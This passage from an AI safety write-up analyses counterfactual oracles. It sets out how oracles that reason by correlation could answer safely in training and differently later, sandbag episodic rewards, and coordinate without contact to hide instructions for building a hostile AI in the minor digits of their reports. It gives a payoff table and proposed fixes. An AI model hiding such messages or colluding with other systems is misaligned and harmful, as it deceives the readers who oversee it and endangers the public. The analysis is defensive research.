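*Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that training may favour the safer kind of reasoning, in which an oracle considers only what its answers cause, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the oracle predicts. But it notes that a clever oracle that also counted correlations would give the same answers during training and behave differently later. Such an oracle could also defeat episodic rewards by giving a slightly worse answer now, because doing so is evidence that its past and future versions will do the same, which would benefit them all.

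#### Coordination without contact

Oracles don't have to be copies for this to happen. Suppose two oracles write long reports about different companies, and each company's unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Each oracle has its own independent 1% draw. Either report could hide instructions in its least important digits that lead readers to build a hostile AI. That AI would force the other company's profit to match the other oracle's forecast, but only if the other report also contained instructions. Assume hiding the instructions adds 0.01 to the squared error. One oracle's expected error in its own erased episodes is then as follows.

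| | Other report is honest | Other report has instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Own report is honest | 4 | 4 |
| Own report has instructions | 4.01 | 0.04 |

An oracle never benefits from its own instructions, because people read them only in episodes where it earns no reward. It does benefit from the other oracle's instructions, which people read in 99% of the episodes that count toward the first oracle's reward. Honesty is best for both oracles if each expects the other to be honest, but including instructions is best if each expects the other to include them. An oracle that sees its own reasoning as a guide to the other's would prefer that both include instructions, and the two could settle on this without communicating.

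Building an oracle that considers only what its answers cause is therefore not enough when someone else builds the other oracle. If the other oracle has visibly committed to including instructions, a purely causal oracle would include them too.

In one suggested repair, the oracle reasons in two stages. It first supposes that its own program, along with anything that copies or predicts it, returns a blank, and works out how the other oracle would respond. A blank offers the other oracle nothing in return, so that oracle stays honest. The first oracle then holds this response fixed and chooses its own best answer, which is also honest. This prevents the arrangement in the table, but it doesn't help if the other oracle would include instructions regardless. The first stage is also itself a logical counterfactual. It requires a rule for deciding which other programs count as copies of the oracle's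 own, and nobody has such a rule.

Using one draw to hide both reports avoids the question, because people then read neither report in any episode that earns a reward. The right-hand column of the table becomes the same as the left, and honesty is best whatever the oracles believe about each other. The owner of a single program can arrange this by hiding the answer from all 1,000 firms at once, which leaves them all without a forecast 1% of the time. Rival owners would have to trust one another to use the same draw.
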